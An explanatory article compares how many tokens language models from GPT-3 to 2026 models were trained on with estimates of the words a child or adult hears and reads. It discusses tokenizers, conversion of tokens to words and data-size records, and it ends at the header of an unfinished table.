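# How much text language models are trained on, compared with the words a person takes in over a lifetime

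## What is compared, and how many words a person takes in

In 2020 OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens of text, while a 20-year-old who reads a great deal has heard and read perhaps 400 million words. Some linguists and psychologists compare such numbers to ask how children learn a language from so little. Others see the mismatch as a reason against using language models as models of the human learner, which *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) describes as a common objection.

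A large language model is a program that continues a text by predicting what comes next. It gets most of this ability from pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. During pretraining, the model predicts each next piece of a very large body of text and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce its errors. These pieces are called tokens, and each may be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a few characters of computer code.

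A person's linguistic input is all the words they hear and read, whether or not the words were meant for them. Each repetition counts, so a child who hears "milk" forty times in a day has taken in forty words. The gap between a person's input and a language model's training text is so wide that people usually state it in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, three are a factor of 1,000, and five are a factor of 100,000.

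The comparison itself is one line of arithmetic:

> input ratio = (training tokens × words per token) ÷ words taken in by a stated age

If every token were a whole word, GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens would be 750 times the 20-year-old's 400 million words, a little under three orders of magnitude. Tokens are usually shorter than words, so the true ratio is lower. The ratio also depends on the person chosen, so the human figure needs as much care as the training figure. Under the same assumption, GPT-3's tokens would be 3,000 times the words taken in by a 13-year-old with a total of 100 million.

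### From a month of talk to a 20-year-old's total

Complete counts of what a person hears are hard to collect, so Michael Frank, a psychologist at Stanford University, extrapolated from samples to get an upper and a lower bound in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023). Others have since used his range.

The upper bound combines the words a person hears and reads. A child in a talkative environment hears around 1 million words a month, or 12 million a year. That comes to 60 million by age five and 240 million by age 20 (Frank rounds this last figure to 200 million). Frank supposes that a 20-year-old has been reading for 10 to 15 years, and for much of that time has read two or three books a week at 100,000 words each. Two books a week come to 10.4 million words a year, and Frank uses 10 million. Fifteen years at that rate adds 150 million words to the 240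 million heard, for a total of about 400 million.

Frank's lower bound assumes a child who hears 100,000 words a month, and it excludes reading. That child has heard 6 million words by age five. At the same rate, the total by age 20 is 24 million, which Frank gives as 30 million. Two fluent 20-year-olds may therefore differ more than tenfold in the number of words they have taken in.

Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, keeps both monthly rates and gives an approximate upper bound of 30 to 40 million words by age three, consistent with 36 months at a million words each. *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024) uses the same upper bound when it estimates that a collection of 5 million words of speech to American children is about 14% of a three-year-old's input. The two estimates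 are not independent, because the 2024 paper cites Frank for the rate, along with some of the older studies behind Frank's own figure.

### Where the rates come from

Much of the evidence goes back to one study that the psychologists Hart and Risley published in 1995. Researchers visited 42 families once a month for 28 months, starting when the child was nine months old. According to *A Naturalistic Home Observational Approach to Preschoolers' Language, Cognition, and Behavior*, a researcher with a hand-held tape recorder followed the child for one hour, at a time the parents chose.

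The figure of 30,000 words a day comes from this study. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses it to convert training sets into years of childhood, and at that rate 100 million words take about nine years. But 30,000 a day looks like the rate of the most talkative homes. *Cognitive Science in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (Dupoux, 2018) puts the results of Hart and Risley and three other studies on a common yearly scale, assuming nine waking hours a day. In the 13 families with the highest social and economic status, adults addressed about 7.1 million words a year to the child. That is roughly 2,150 words an hour, or 30,000 over the 14-hour day that Hart and Risley assumed. Dupoux gets nearly the same daily number with a nine-hour day by adding overheard speech, which brings the total to 11.0 million words a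 year. For the six poorest families, the total is 3.3 million a year, or some 9,000 words a day.

Scaling one hour up to a whole day is risky. Hart and Risley's visits tended to fall in the early evening, when families talk a lot, and people may talk more with an observer in the room. Infants also hear two to four times as many nouns per minute in hour-long home videos as in daylong audio recordings.

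Frank's 2026 paper gives a middle value as well as the bounds. It pools hand-transcribed speech around 42 children from two earlier studies, including Hart and Risley's, and finds an average of 1,537 words an hour. At twelve waking hours a day, or 365 hours a month, that is 561,000 words a month and about 20 million by age three. A child one standard deviation above the average hears 1.71 times as much, or 960,000 words a month. If hourly rates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, roughly one child in six or seven hears more than a million words a month, so Frank is right to call that upper bound soft.

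Daylong recordings avoid relying on a single hour that may not be typical. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, bases its estimate of how many words children hear on daylong recordings by Gilkerson and colleagues (2017). In that study, children up to four years old from 329 families in the Denver area wore a small recorder in a clothing pocket for 12 hours at a time, and software estimated how many adult words reached it. The average was around 12,300 a day, or 4.5 million a year, and it barely changed with age after the first few months. For the challenge, Warstadt and colleagues use a range of 2 to 7 million words a year, multiply by 12 years to get 24 to 84 million, and round up to 100 million. Elsewhere they state the result as fewer than 100 million words by age 13.

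That figure extends Gilkerson's recordings, which stop at age four, in a straight line over the next eight years. It also leaves out reading, which the recorder cannot detect. A 12-year-old who had heard words at Frank's upper rate would have heard 144 million, not counting reading. So 100 million is a generous estimate for an ordinary child but too low for some.

Other recordings give similar figures. *A Naturalistic Home Observational Approach to Preschoolers' Language, Cognition, and Behavior* reviews studies that report averages of 972 to 2,729 adult words an hour, which would be 4.3 to 12 million a year over 12-hour days. Samples have also grown. Bergelson and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 40,000 hours of audio from 1,001 children aged two to 48 months.

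*The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton study, comes closest to a direct count. It used cameras and microphones in the homes of 15 American families, running for 12 to 14 hours a day through much of each child's first 1,000 days. For the eight children whose data have been analysed, automatic transcription of the speech near the child produced between 6 and 27 million words each. Each child had between 495 and 990 days of recording, so the child with 27 million words heard at least 27,000 on an average recorded day, and the child with 6 million heard at most about 12,000. Over a year, those rates come to roughly 10 million and 4.4 million words. Both are within Frank's band, and neither required estimating a day's words from an hour's. The recordings don't include what the children heard away from home.

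Estimates from outside North America are fewer and rest on small samples. In Dupoux's table, six children in a rural Mayan-speaking community heard an average of 4.5 million words a year, and one Dutch child, recorded for whole days between six and nine months of age, heard 9.3 million. The table also includes figures from the United States that fall above and below Frank's range. Six English-speaking city children averaged 18.2 million words a year, compared with Frank's maximum of 12 million, while one child in a low-income Spanish-speaking family heard fewer than half a million. Dupoux converted utterances and hours into words for some of these figures and warns that the results are rough.

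### What the count takes in

These numbers differ partly because researchers count different things as input. Speech to the child is only a portion of the speech around the child, and that portion varies widely. Of the 9.3 million words a year spoken around the Dutch child, people addressed only 1.4 million to the child. In the Mayan community, it was 2.1 million of 4.5 million. Warstadt and colleagues note that the amount of child-directed speech can vary by a factor of ten or more across cultures and social groups. Their own figure of 100 million words includes overheard speech, as do Frank's bounds. An author who counted only speech to the child could report a gap between models and children several times wider.

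Even measuring the speech around a child requires a rule for what counts as audible. Scaff, Casillas and colleagues studied a day's speech around 24 young children among the Tsimane', who forage and farm on a small scale in lowland Bolivia. They found four times as much input when they included overlapping talk, background talk and vocal sounds that are not words as when they counted only near and clear speech.

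The estimates mostly leave out television, radio and recorded talk. Gilkerson's software classifies electronic sound separately and excludes it from the adult word count, and Frank defines input as language from the people around the child. This omission could matter more for adults than for infants. At the 400 milliseconds per word that Dupoux assumes, an hour of unbroken speech contains 9,000 words, so an hour of talk radio every day would add as much as 3.3 million words a year.

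Reading makes the largest difference after early childhood. Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026), in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases...*, cite Levy and colleagues (2012) for an average of about 350 million words by college age, with no breakdown into listening and reading. Spread over 20 years, that is 17.5 million words a year. The total is close to Frank's 400 million, but Frank's figure is a rough ceiling for a heavy reader, while Levy's is for the average student-aged person, so they cannot both be right about the same population. The disagreement is over a factor of about two, which is small compared with the gap of several orders of magnitude between people and models. Houghton and colleagues also caution that a person's "tokens" and a model's may not be comparable at all, since people encounter language in a rich setting and models get only text.

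| Estimate | Words | Age or period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank, lower bound | 30 million | by age 20 | speech at 100,000 words a month, no reading |
| Frank, upper bound | 400 million | by age 20 | speech at 1 million words a month, plus reading |
| Frank (2026), upper bound | 30–40 million | by age three | speech |
| Warstadt and colleagues | 24–84 million, rounded up to 100 million | by age 12 | adult speech, including overheard |
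| Ziv and colleagues, from Hart and Risley | 11 million | per year | speech at 30,000 words a day |
| Houghton and colleagues, from Levy | 350 million | by college age | no breakdown |
| Raviv and colleagues | 6–27 million | 495–990 days of recording | transcribed speech near the child at home |

### A lifetime, and three yardsticks

None of these figures goes past early adulthood, so a lifetime total has to be calculated, here by extending Frank's rates to age 80. The low estimate is about 100 million words (80 years at 1.2 million a year). The high estimate is about 1.7 billion, made up of 960 million heard (80 years at 12 million a year) and 700 million read (70 years at 10 million a year).

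The weak point is the assumption that adults hear words at the same rate as small children. Frank checked four sets of recordings and found no appreciable change in the hourly rate between 8 and 36 months of age, but this is little evidence of the rate for a person of 50, who may work alone or in a call centre. The total also depends on the reading rate chosen. Someone who read nothing would take in 960 million words, and someone who finished three books every week for 70 years would pass 2 billion. Still, the total is hard to push much higher, and it fits a remark by Warstadt and colleagues that the 3 billion words used to train BERT, an early language model, are well over what a human meets in a lifetime.

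The following sections use three of these totals for comparison. Each is towards the high end of what people of that age take in, so ratios based on them will understate the gap for most people.

- **100 million words:** a child by age 13, from speech alone.
- **400 million words:** a literate 20-year-old, at Frank's upper bound.
- **1.7 billion words:** a steady reader's 80 years, by the calculation above.

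## Counting a model's training tokens, from GPT-3 to 2026

A developer can count training text exactly, which nobody can do for the words a child hears, but can count it in two ways. Dataset size is the number of tokens in the collected text, with each counted once. Tokens processed is the number used in training, which counts repeated text every time it is used and excludes text that is never used. GPT-3 had a dataset of 499 billion tokens and processed 300 billion, and later writers quote either number.

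Both come from Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They collected text from five sources and chose how often to sample each, favouring those they considered better. Training covered less than half of the text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but went through Wikipedia more than three times.

| Source | Tokens collected (billions) | Passes during training | Distinct tokens read (billions) |
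|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 | 0.44 | 180 |
| Books2 | 55 | 0.43 | 24 |
| WebText2 (linked web pages) | 19 | 2.9 | 19 |
| Books1 | 12 | 1.9 | 12 |
| Wikipedia | 3 | 3.4 | 3 |
| Total | 499 | | 238 |

The last column is calculated on the assumption that no passage from Common Crawl or Books2 was repeated during training. By this calculation, GPT-3 was trained on about 240 billion distinct tokens, fewer than either number people usually quote. Brown and colleagues had enough web text to train their largest model without repeating any, but they chose to repeat some better text and accept a little overfitting.

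Tokens processed is a better match than dataset size for comparison with people, because the human totals also count every repetition, but it is often harder to find. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public record of AI models, lists dataset sizes but has filled in the number of passes over the data for only 22% of its models.

Sometimes simple arithmetic fills the gap. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, and parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts. For the usual kind of language model, Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives this rule of thumb:

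> training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens processed

For GPT-3 that is 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens, or 3.15 × 10²³ operations, close to the 3.1 × 10²³ in Epoch's record. The same row lists the dataset size as 370 billion, which matches neither the 300 billion tokens used in training nor the 499 billion in the full dataset. It is close to three-quarters of 499 billion, so someone probably converted the tokens into words (the column mixes the two units).

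The rule also helps with Llama 4, a family of models that Meta released in April 2025. Epoch records a dataset of 30 trillion tokens for both Scout and Maverick, which each use 17 billion parameters per token. But the compute it records implies that Scout was trained on about 40 trillion tokens and Maverick on about 22 trillion. Scout must have been trained on some of the data more than once, and Maverick probably wasn't trained on all of it.

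### The disclosed runs

The table below gives the number of tokens processed where it is known or can be calculated from the compute. The token counts for the models from Chinchilla to Qwen3 come from Epoch's record. Most of the later counts come from the developers: the Chinese company Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). For Microsoft's model, the technology news site The Stack quotes the developer's model card, and Lockwood's *MAI-1* gives the number of parameters.

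Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of their parameters, called the active parameters, for any one token. Tokens per parameter can therefore be calculated with either total or active parameters, and the table gives both.

| Model | Published | Tokens (trillions) | Parameters, total / active (billions) | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
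| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 0.3 | 175 / 175 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 1.4 | 70 / 70 | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 2 | 70 / 70 | 29 | 29 |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 15 | 70 / 70 | 210 | 210 |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 15 | 8 / 8 | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 15 | 671 / 37 | 22 | 410 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | about 40, text and images | 109 / 17 | 370 | 2,400 |
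| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 36 | 235 / 22 | 150 | 1,600 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 | 1,000 / 32 | 16 | 480 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | June 2026 | 32 | 284 / 13 | 110 | 2,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | June 2026 | 33 | 1,600 / 49 | 21 | 670 |
| MAI-Base-1 (Microsoft) | 2026 | 30 | 1,000 / 35 | 30 | 860 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | October 2026 | 30, of which 27 in a text-only stage | 1,020 / 42 | 29 | 710 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | October 2026 | 48, of which 26 in a text-only stage | 310 / 15 | 150 | 3,200 |

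Larger models aren't always trained on more tokens. Xiaomi trained its smaller model on 18 trillion more tokens than its larger one. For Moonshot's newest model, the abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) gives 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as Kimi K2, but no token count.

Developers also split text into tokens differently, so the counts are not all in the same unit. *Motif 3* (2026) puts its training text at 12.5 trillion tokens with its own tokenizer and at more than 15 trillion with each of the tokenizers it uses for comparison.

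These counts cover pretraining only. Later stages have grown too, particularly reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward the better attempts. Each reinforcement learning step for MiMo-V2.6 took 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens, so a few hundred steps would add about a trillion. Most of this is text that the model wrote or got back from software tools, so it is not very comparable to what a person hears and reads.

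### Why the counts rose

Brown and colleagues, who built GPT-3 at OpenAI, believed that extra compute should go mainly toward more parameters, so they trained much larger models on far fewer tokens than was usual at the time. DeepMind took a similar approach in 2021 with Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, or about one token per parameter.

In 2022 researchers at DeepMind concluded that models like these were undertrained. They had trained more than 400 smaller models of different sizes on different amounts of text to see which combination gave the best predictions for a fixed amount of compute. They found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this with Chinchilla, which did better than Gopher with roughly as much compute, a quarter of the parameters and almost five times the text.

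With 20 tokens per parameter, the rule of thumb for compute becomes 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², where N is the number of parameters. Setting this equal to GPT-3's compute gives an N of about 51 billion. So by DeepMind's rule, OpenAI would have got a better model for the same compute with 51 billion parameters, less than a third of GPT-3's size, and a trillion tokens, more than three times the text GPT-3 was trained on.

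By this equation, training tokens rise with the square root of compute. The compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), so a developer who kept to 20 tokens per parameter would have increased its training text by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, every year.

Developers soon trained models on well over 20 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's rule gives the best model for a given amount of training compute, but it leaves out the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Running a model takes roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, and a popular model may produce trillions of tokens. Developers can therefore save compute overall by training a small model on far more tokens than the rule recommends, even though a larger model would make better use of the training compute.

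Meta trained Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter. Under DeepMind's rule, a model of that size would be trained on only 160 billion tokens. The training took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and by the same rule the best use of that much compute was a model with 77 billion parameters trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. That model would probably have been better, but it would have needed nearly ten times as much compute to generate each token. The extra training made Llama 3 8B much stronger than an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens, without increasing the compute needed to run it.

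Smaller developers now do this too. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Japanese model with 8 billion parameters trained on 10.5 trillion tokens, about 1,300 per parameter.

But a high ratio does not always reflect a decision about running costs. In 2020, Brown and colleagues trained eight models of different sizes on the same 300 billion tokens, so the smallest, with 125 million parameters, had 2,400 tokens per parameter.

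### How fast the counts have grown

Epoch AI estimates that language datasets grow by a factor of 3.7 a year, and people often apply this rate to the leading models. The accompanying record isn't limited to those models. It covers September 2010 to August 2025, and many of its early entries are academic models trained on small standard test collections. Seven of the models from 2017 were trained on only about one or two million words or tokens each, while only one entry from 2023 onwards is below a billion. Part of the measured growth therefore probably comes from small academic models dropping out of the record, not from the largest datasets getting larger.

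Comparing two large training runs gives a lower rate. GPT-3 (May 2020) was trained on 300 billion tokens, and Qwen3 (April 2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 36 trillion. The count rose 120-fold in 4.9 years, or about 2.7 times a year, a little faster than DeepMind's rule alone would give. At 3.7 times a year, it would have risen more than 600-fold, to nearly 190 trillion. The rate falls to 2.4 if the comparison starts from the 499 billion tokens in GPT-3's dataset instead of the 300 billion it processed in training.

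A rate from two endpoints is only as good as the endpoints, and some of Epoch's entries are rough. Epoch labels each record by how far off it could be, and it treats the ranges as 90% confidence intervals:

- **Confident:** within a factor of 3 either way.
- **Likely:** within a factor of 10.
- **Speculative:** within a factor of 31.

If one endpoint were off by a factor of ten, the growth rate of 2.7 times a year could be as low as 1.7 or as high as 4.3. The entries for GPT-3 and Qwen3 should be far more accurate than that, since Epoch sees little room for error in numbers that developers report directly.

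### Since April 2025

The rise in disclosed training text seems to have stopped for now. If it had continued at 2.7 times a year, Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens would have grown to about 160 trillion by October 2026, and none of the later runs in the table comes near that. DeepSeek more than doubled its own count, from 15 trillion to 33 trillion, but that only brought it close to Alibaba's count from a year earlier.

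Only MiMo-V2.6-Flash has a larger total, at 48 trillion tokens, and not all of them are text. Xiaomi trained the model on 26 trillion tokens of text, then on 22 trillion more in a stage that added images, video and audio. That second stage may well include ordinary text, so the model's text total is somewhere between 26 and 48 trillion. In January, *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reported 27 trillion for an earlier model, so Xiaomi's text-only training has stayed about the same size while the other material has grown.

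This evidence covers only the developers who publish counts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not say how many tokens they trained their current flagship models on, and any of them may have passed 36 trillion long ago. In November 2026 OpenAI did publish a chart of how well its base models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, predict held-out computer code. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the chart as rare openness from a closed lab and as evidence that pretraining is still bringing gains. But better prediction can come from more text, better text, a larger model or a better method, so the chart doesn't show whether token counts have kept rising.

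### Numbers that nobody disclosed

Lists of training runs often use estimates where developers haven't published a count. OpenAI never published one for GPT-4, and the usual estimate of its dataset size is the 4.9 trillion in Epoch AI's record. Epoch uses GPT-4 as an example of a "speculative" entry, because its compute figure relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of training. If the dataset figure were off by the factor of 31 that this label allows in either direction, the true size could be anywhere between 160 billion and 150 trillion. The estimate may be more accurate than that, since the label describes the least certain number in a record, which is usually compute. Epoch also notes that some developers disclose only that they used "trillions" of data points.

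The entry for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download in August 2025, is more misleading because it would be the largest dataset in the record. Epoch lists 150 trillion tokens for it, four times Qwen3's count and more than six times the 23 trillion listed for gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model OpenAI released the same day.

The 150 trillion tokens recorded for gpt-oss-120b were probably worked back from compute. Epoch records 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations for the model, which has about 5.1 billion active parameters. Under the compute rule, dividing the operations by six times the active parameters gives 160 trillion tokens, close to the recorded figure. If much of that compute went into reinforcement learning, or if the compute estimate is too high, the token figure is too high as well. It doesn't belong in a series of disclosed counts, and using it as the latest point would show a jump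 in 2025 that may never have happened.

### How much text there is

The supply of human writing also limits training data. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that people had written about 300 trillion usable tokens of public text, and forecast that language models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if the trend continued. Unfiltered text is more plentiful, and Epoch puts Common Crawl at hundreds of trillions of words, but filtering can remove nearly all of it. Brown and colleagues started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl and kept 570 gigabytes.

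Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens equal 12% of the estimated stock of 300 trillion. If training sets had grown from there by a factor of 3.7 a year, they would have matched the stock around the end of 2026, at the early edge of the forecast. At a factor of 2.7 a year, they would match it in mid-2027. The disclosed training runs of 2026 are still only about a tenth the size of the stock, which suggests that the forecast's early dates were too early.

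The limit may already constrain developers, because the best text runs out well before the rest. *Kimi K2* cites the limited supply of high-quality human data in explaining the choice of a training method that learns more from each token. Developers can also add text written by language models, which the 300 trillion figure excludes. Microsoft chose not to. According to the model card quoted by The Stack, the 30 trillion tokens came from public and licensed human sources, and the company tried to remove AI-generated text from what it had collected.

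## Converting tokens into words

Developers count training text in tokens, while the human totals are in words, so comparing them requires a figure for words per token. Most people use 0.75, a fair average for everyday English, but the true figure depends on the kind of text and on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens.

### How a tokenizer gets its vocabulary

Many developers build their tokenizers with byte-pair encoding. Philip Gage described it in 1994 as a way to compress data, and Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted it in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) to split words into pieces for translation software. The method starts with a vocabulary of single characters. A program counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a sample of text, merges the most common pair into a new symbol, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size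 the developer wants. The 2015 version never merges symbols across word boundaries.

Suppose the sample contains "the" six times, "then" three times and "hen" twice, which makes 11 words.

| Step | Merge | Times the pair occurs | Vocabulary size | Tokens in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | | 4 (t, h, e, n) | 36 |
| 1 | h + e → he | 11 | 5 | 25 |
| 2 | t + he → the | 9 | 6 | 16 |
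| 3 | the + n → then | 3 | 7 | 13 |

If the developer stops there, "the" and "then" take one token each and "hen" takes two ("he" and "n"). The 11 words take 13 tokens, or about 0.85 words per token. A word that wasn't in the sample is split further, so "ten" takes three tokens, one for each letter.

Real vocabularies are far larger (32,000 tokens for Llama 2 and 128,000 for Llama 3), but common words still get their own token and rare words are still split. Cook gives the example "Chuck Mangione plays the flugelhorn." in *The difference between tokens and words*. The tokenizer splits "Mangione" into two tokens and "flugelhorn" into four, so with the full stop the five words take ten tokens, or 0.5 words per token. (Cook counts nine, but leaves "the" out of the list of tokens.) OpenAI's *What are tokens?* uses a nine-word remark by Wayne Gretzky, which takes 11 tokens, or 0.82 words per token.

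### Where 0.75 comes from

The rule that a token is roughly three-quarters of a word began as OpenAI's guidance for GPT-3's tokenizer. Epoch AI's *Measuring dataset size in Machine Learning* quotes the original wording, which also equates a token with about four characters of common English text. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* still gives both figures as rough estimates for English, and warns that token counts for the same text can differ between models. Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts 100 tokens at 60 to 80 English words for the Gemini models.

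Four characters per token and 0.75 words per token imply 5.33 characters per word, including the space. Dividing another tokenizer's characters per token by 5.33 converts that figure to words per token, which developers publish less often.

### The same text in different tokenizers

Meta changed the tokenizer between Llama 2 and Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), this raised the average token length in a sample of English from 3.17 characters to 3.94. At 5.33 characters per word, that is 0.59 words per token for Llama 2 and 0.74 for Llama 3.

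If all the training text had been English like this sample, Llama 2's 2 trillion tokens would be 1.2 trillion words and Llama 3's 15 trillion would be 11 trillion. The number of words would have risen 9.3-fold, compared with 7.5-fold for tokens, so the token counts would understate the growth in words by about a fifth.

The number of words per token depends on the text sampled, even for one tokenizer. *Megrez-Omni Technical Report* (2025), on a Chinese and English model, measures Llama 2's tokenizer at 3.78 bytes per token of English, which is about 3.78 characters because nearly every English character takes one byte. That is 19% more than Meta found, and would raise Llama 2's figure from 0.59 words per token to 0.71. The choice of English sample therefore changes the figure almost as much as Meta's change of tokenizer did.

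Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026), in *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, compared ten current tokenizers on eight kinds of text. For six of them, including essays, web pages and code, the most efficient tokenizer fitted roughly 20% to 50% more characters into a token than the least efficient. For the other two, strings of digits and emojis, it fitted twice as many.

They also tested the rule of 0.75 words per token on the 10,000 most common English words and called it an oversimplification. The tokenizers of Claude and Gemini averaged well above 0.75 for the first 5,000 words, while those of DeepSeek and Mistral averaged closer to 0.6 over the whole list. The averages were 0.35 to 0.45 for words picked at random from a large English dictionary database.

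These averages don't apply directly to training text, because each word in the list counts only once. In ordinary prose, words like "the" and "of" appear often, which raises the number of words per token, while punctuation lowers it.

### Text the rule does not fit

Chinese and Japanese writers don't put spaces between words, so counting words requires a rule for where each word ends. *The African Language Tax* (2026), a comparison of tokenizers across languages, applies one Unicode standard for word boundaries to every language. Epoch's guide relies on dictionaries, and gives the example of a Japanese verb form that could count as one word or six. It assumes one word per token for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, but describes its conversion figures as mainly "guesstimates".

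That guess looks too high for Chinese. The guide also assumes 167 million Chinese words per gigabyte, or 6 bytes per word, and the Megrez report puts Llama 2's tokenizer at 1.87 bytes per token of Chinese. That comes to 0.3 words per token, so the 0.75 rule would overstate the number of words by a factor of 2.4. Megrez's developers built their own tokenizer on more Chinese text, and it averages 5.02 bytes per token, or 0.84 words, so the rule would slightly understate the number. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on LLM Tokenizers* (2026) finds that most GPT tokenizers also break Hindi and Japanese into far more tokens than a multilingual tokenizer does, though the gap is much smaller for OpenAI's newer o200k_base. The rule therefore usually gives too many words for languages other than English, and the error is largest with older tokenizers.

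In mathematics and technical writing, counting words makes sense for the prose but much less for the formulas. Roberts and colleagues found about 25% more characters per token in essays than in technical papers, so the rule of 0.75 words per token overestimates the number of words in technical text.

Word counts mean little for code. Current tokenizers fit about as many characters into a token of Python as into a token of an essay, but many of the characters in Python are indentation, brackets and invented names, so applying the tokens-to-words rule to code overstates the number of words. Hardly anyone takes in code as part of learning a language, so for this comparison it is best to count code as zero words.

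Converting a total that includes image or audio tokens at 0.75 words per token overstates the number of words, sometimes by a lot. Image tokens contain no words. Speech recordings do contain words, but the number of audio tokens per word depends on how finely the developer divides the sound. For MiMo-V2.6-Flash, converting all 48 trillion tokens gives 36 trillion words, while converting only the 26 trillion from the text-only stage gives about 20 trillion. Meta avoided this problem with its largest Llama 3 model by reporting a total for text tokens alone, 15.6 trillion.

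The conversion rule works as well for machine-written and rephrased text as for human writing of the same kind. If a developer has a model rewrite an article ten times, all ten versions should be counted as words processed. But the total then overstates how much separate human writing the model has learned from.

The table roughly estimates the combined effect by applying Meta's data mix for Llama 3 to 15 trillion tokens. About half the tokens in that mix were general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages.

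| Kind of text | Tokens (trillions) | Words per token | Words (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 7.5 | 0.74 | 5.5 |
| Mathematics and reasoning | 3.75 | 0.59 | 2.2 |
| Code | 2.55 | 0 | 0 |
| Other languages | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total | 15 | 0.55 | 8.3 |

The 0.59 words per token for mathematics is Llama 3's English figure, reduced to match the gap between essays and technical papers. The 0.5 for other languages is a guess, but raising it to 0.75 would add only 0.3 trillion words to the table's total of 8.3 trillion. Treating code as ordinary prose would raise the total more, to about 10 trillion. The simple rule gives 11 trillion, about a third more than the table.

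### Words and tokens in Epoch AI's record

Epoch chose words as its unit because token counts depend on the tokenizer, and it aimed only for the right order of magnitude. *Measuring dataset size in Machine Learning* uses GPT-3 as an example, multiplying its 499 billion tokens by 0.75 to get 374 billion words, which explains the 370 billion in the record.

Later entries don't follow the guide. Epoch AI lists 1.4 trillion for Chinchilla, 15 trillion for Llama 3 70B and 36 trillion for Qwen3, which are the developers' unconverted token counts. The entries for Llama 2 models, which Meta released on the same day, seem to mix words and tokens. Epoch AI lists 1.5 trillion for the version with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion for the one with 70 billion. But the compute listed for the smaller model, 8.4 × 10²² operations, also works out at 2 trillion tokens by the usual rule of six operations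 per parameter per token.

The confusion has spread to people who reuse the data. In July 2026, Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* gave the unit for language as words in one description and as tokens in another. By late November, the organisation had a rebuilt page, *Notable AI models*, whose notes mention training data size but give no unit.

A series that starts in words and ends in tokens overstates total growth by a factor of 1.33 (1 ÷ 0.75), which adds about 6% a year over five years. From the GPT-3 entry to the Qwen3 entry, the record shows a 97-fold rise, or 2.5 times a year. If the starting point is GPT-3's 499 billion tokens instead, the rise is 72-fold, or 2.4 times a year. Over the 15 years of Epoch's whole series, the same factor would add only about 2% a year, so it hardly affects the estimate of 3.7 times a year.

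The mismatch is a bigger problem for someone looking up a single model. GPT-3's figure of 370 billion is already in words, so anyone who mistakes it for tokens and multiplies by 0.75 gets a word count that is too low, about 280 billion.

### Correcting a published ratio

A comparison published in August 2026 reported that a model trained on 15 trillion tokens gets 150,000 times more text than a child who gets 100 million words. That ratio divides tokens by words. At 0.75 words per token, 15 trillion tokens are 11.25 trillion words, and the ratio falls to about 112,000. At 0.55 words per token, the figure from Llama 3's data mix, it falls to about 83,000.

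The ratio depends more on which child the model is compared with than on how tokens are converted into words. That same month, Frank told *MIT Technology Review* that toddlers start producing sentences after taking in around 10 to 30 million words (Wilkins, 2026, *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*). The same 11.25 trillion words is 375,000 times the higher figure and more than a million times the lower one.

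For a model trained mostly on English text, converting tokens into words rarely changes the ratio by more than a factor of two. That is small next to a gap of five orders of magnitude, but it makes the second digit of 150,000 meaningless. The ratio is better given to one significant figure with its unit, as about 100,000 words of training text for every word a child hears by age 13.

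## The ratio year by year, and how to read it

At 0.75 words per token, the input ratio between Qwen3 and a child who has heard 100 million words by age 13 is:

> (36,000,000,000,000 tokens × 0.75 words per token) ÷ 100,000,000 words = 270,000

The table repeats the calculation for one model per year, with each of the three human totals. Using the 0.55 words per token estimated for Llama 3's training mix would make the ratios about a quarter lower.

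| Year | Model | Tokens (trillions) | Words (trillions) | Ratio to 100 million words (age 13) | Ratio to 400 million words (age 20) | Ratio to 1.7 billion words (age 80) |
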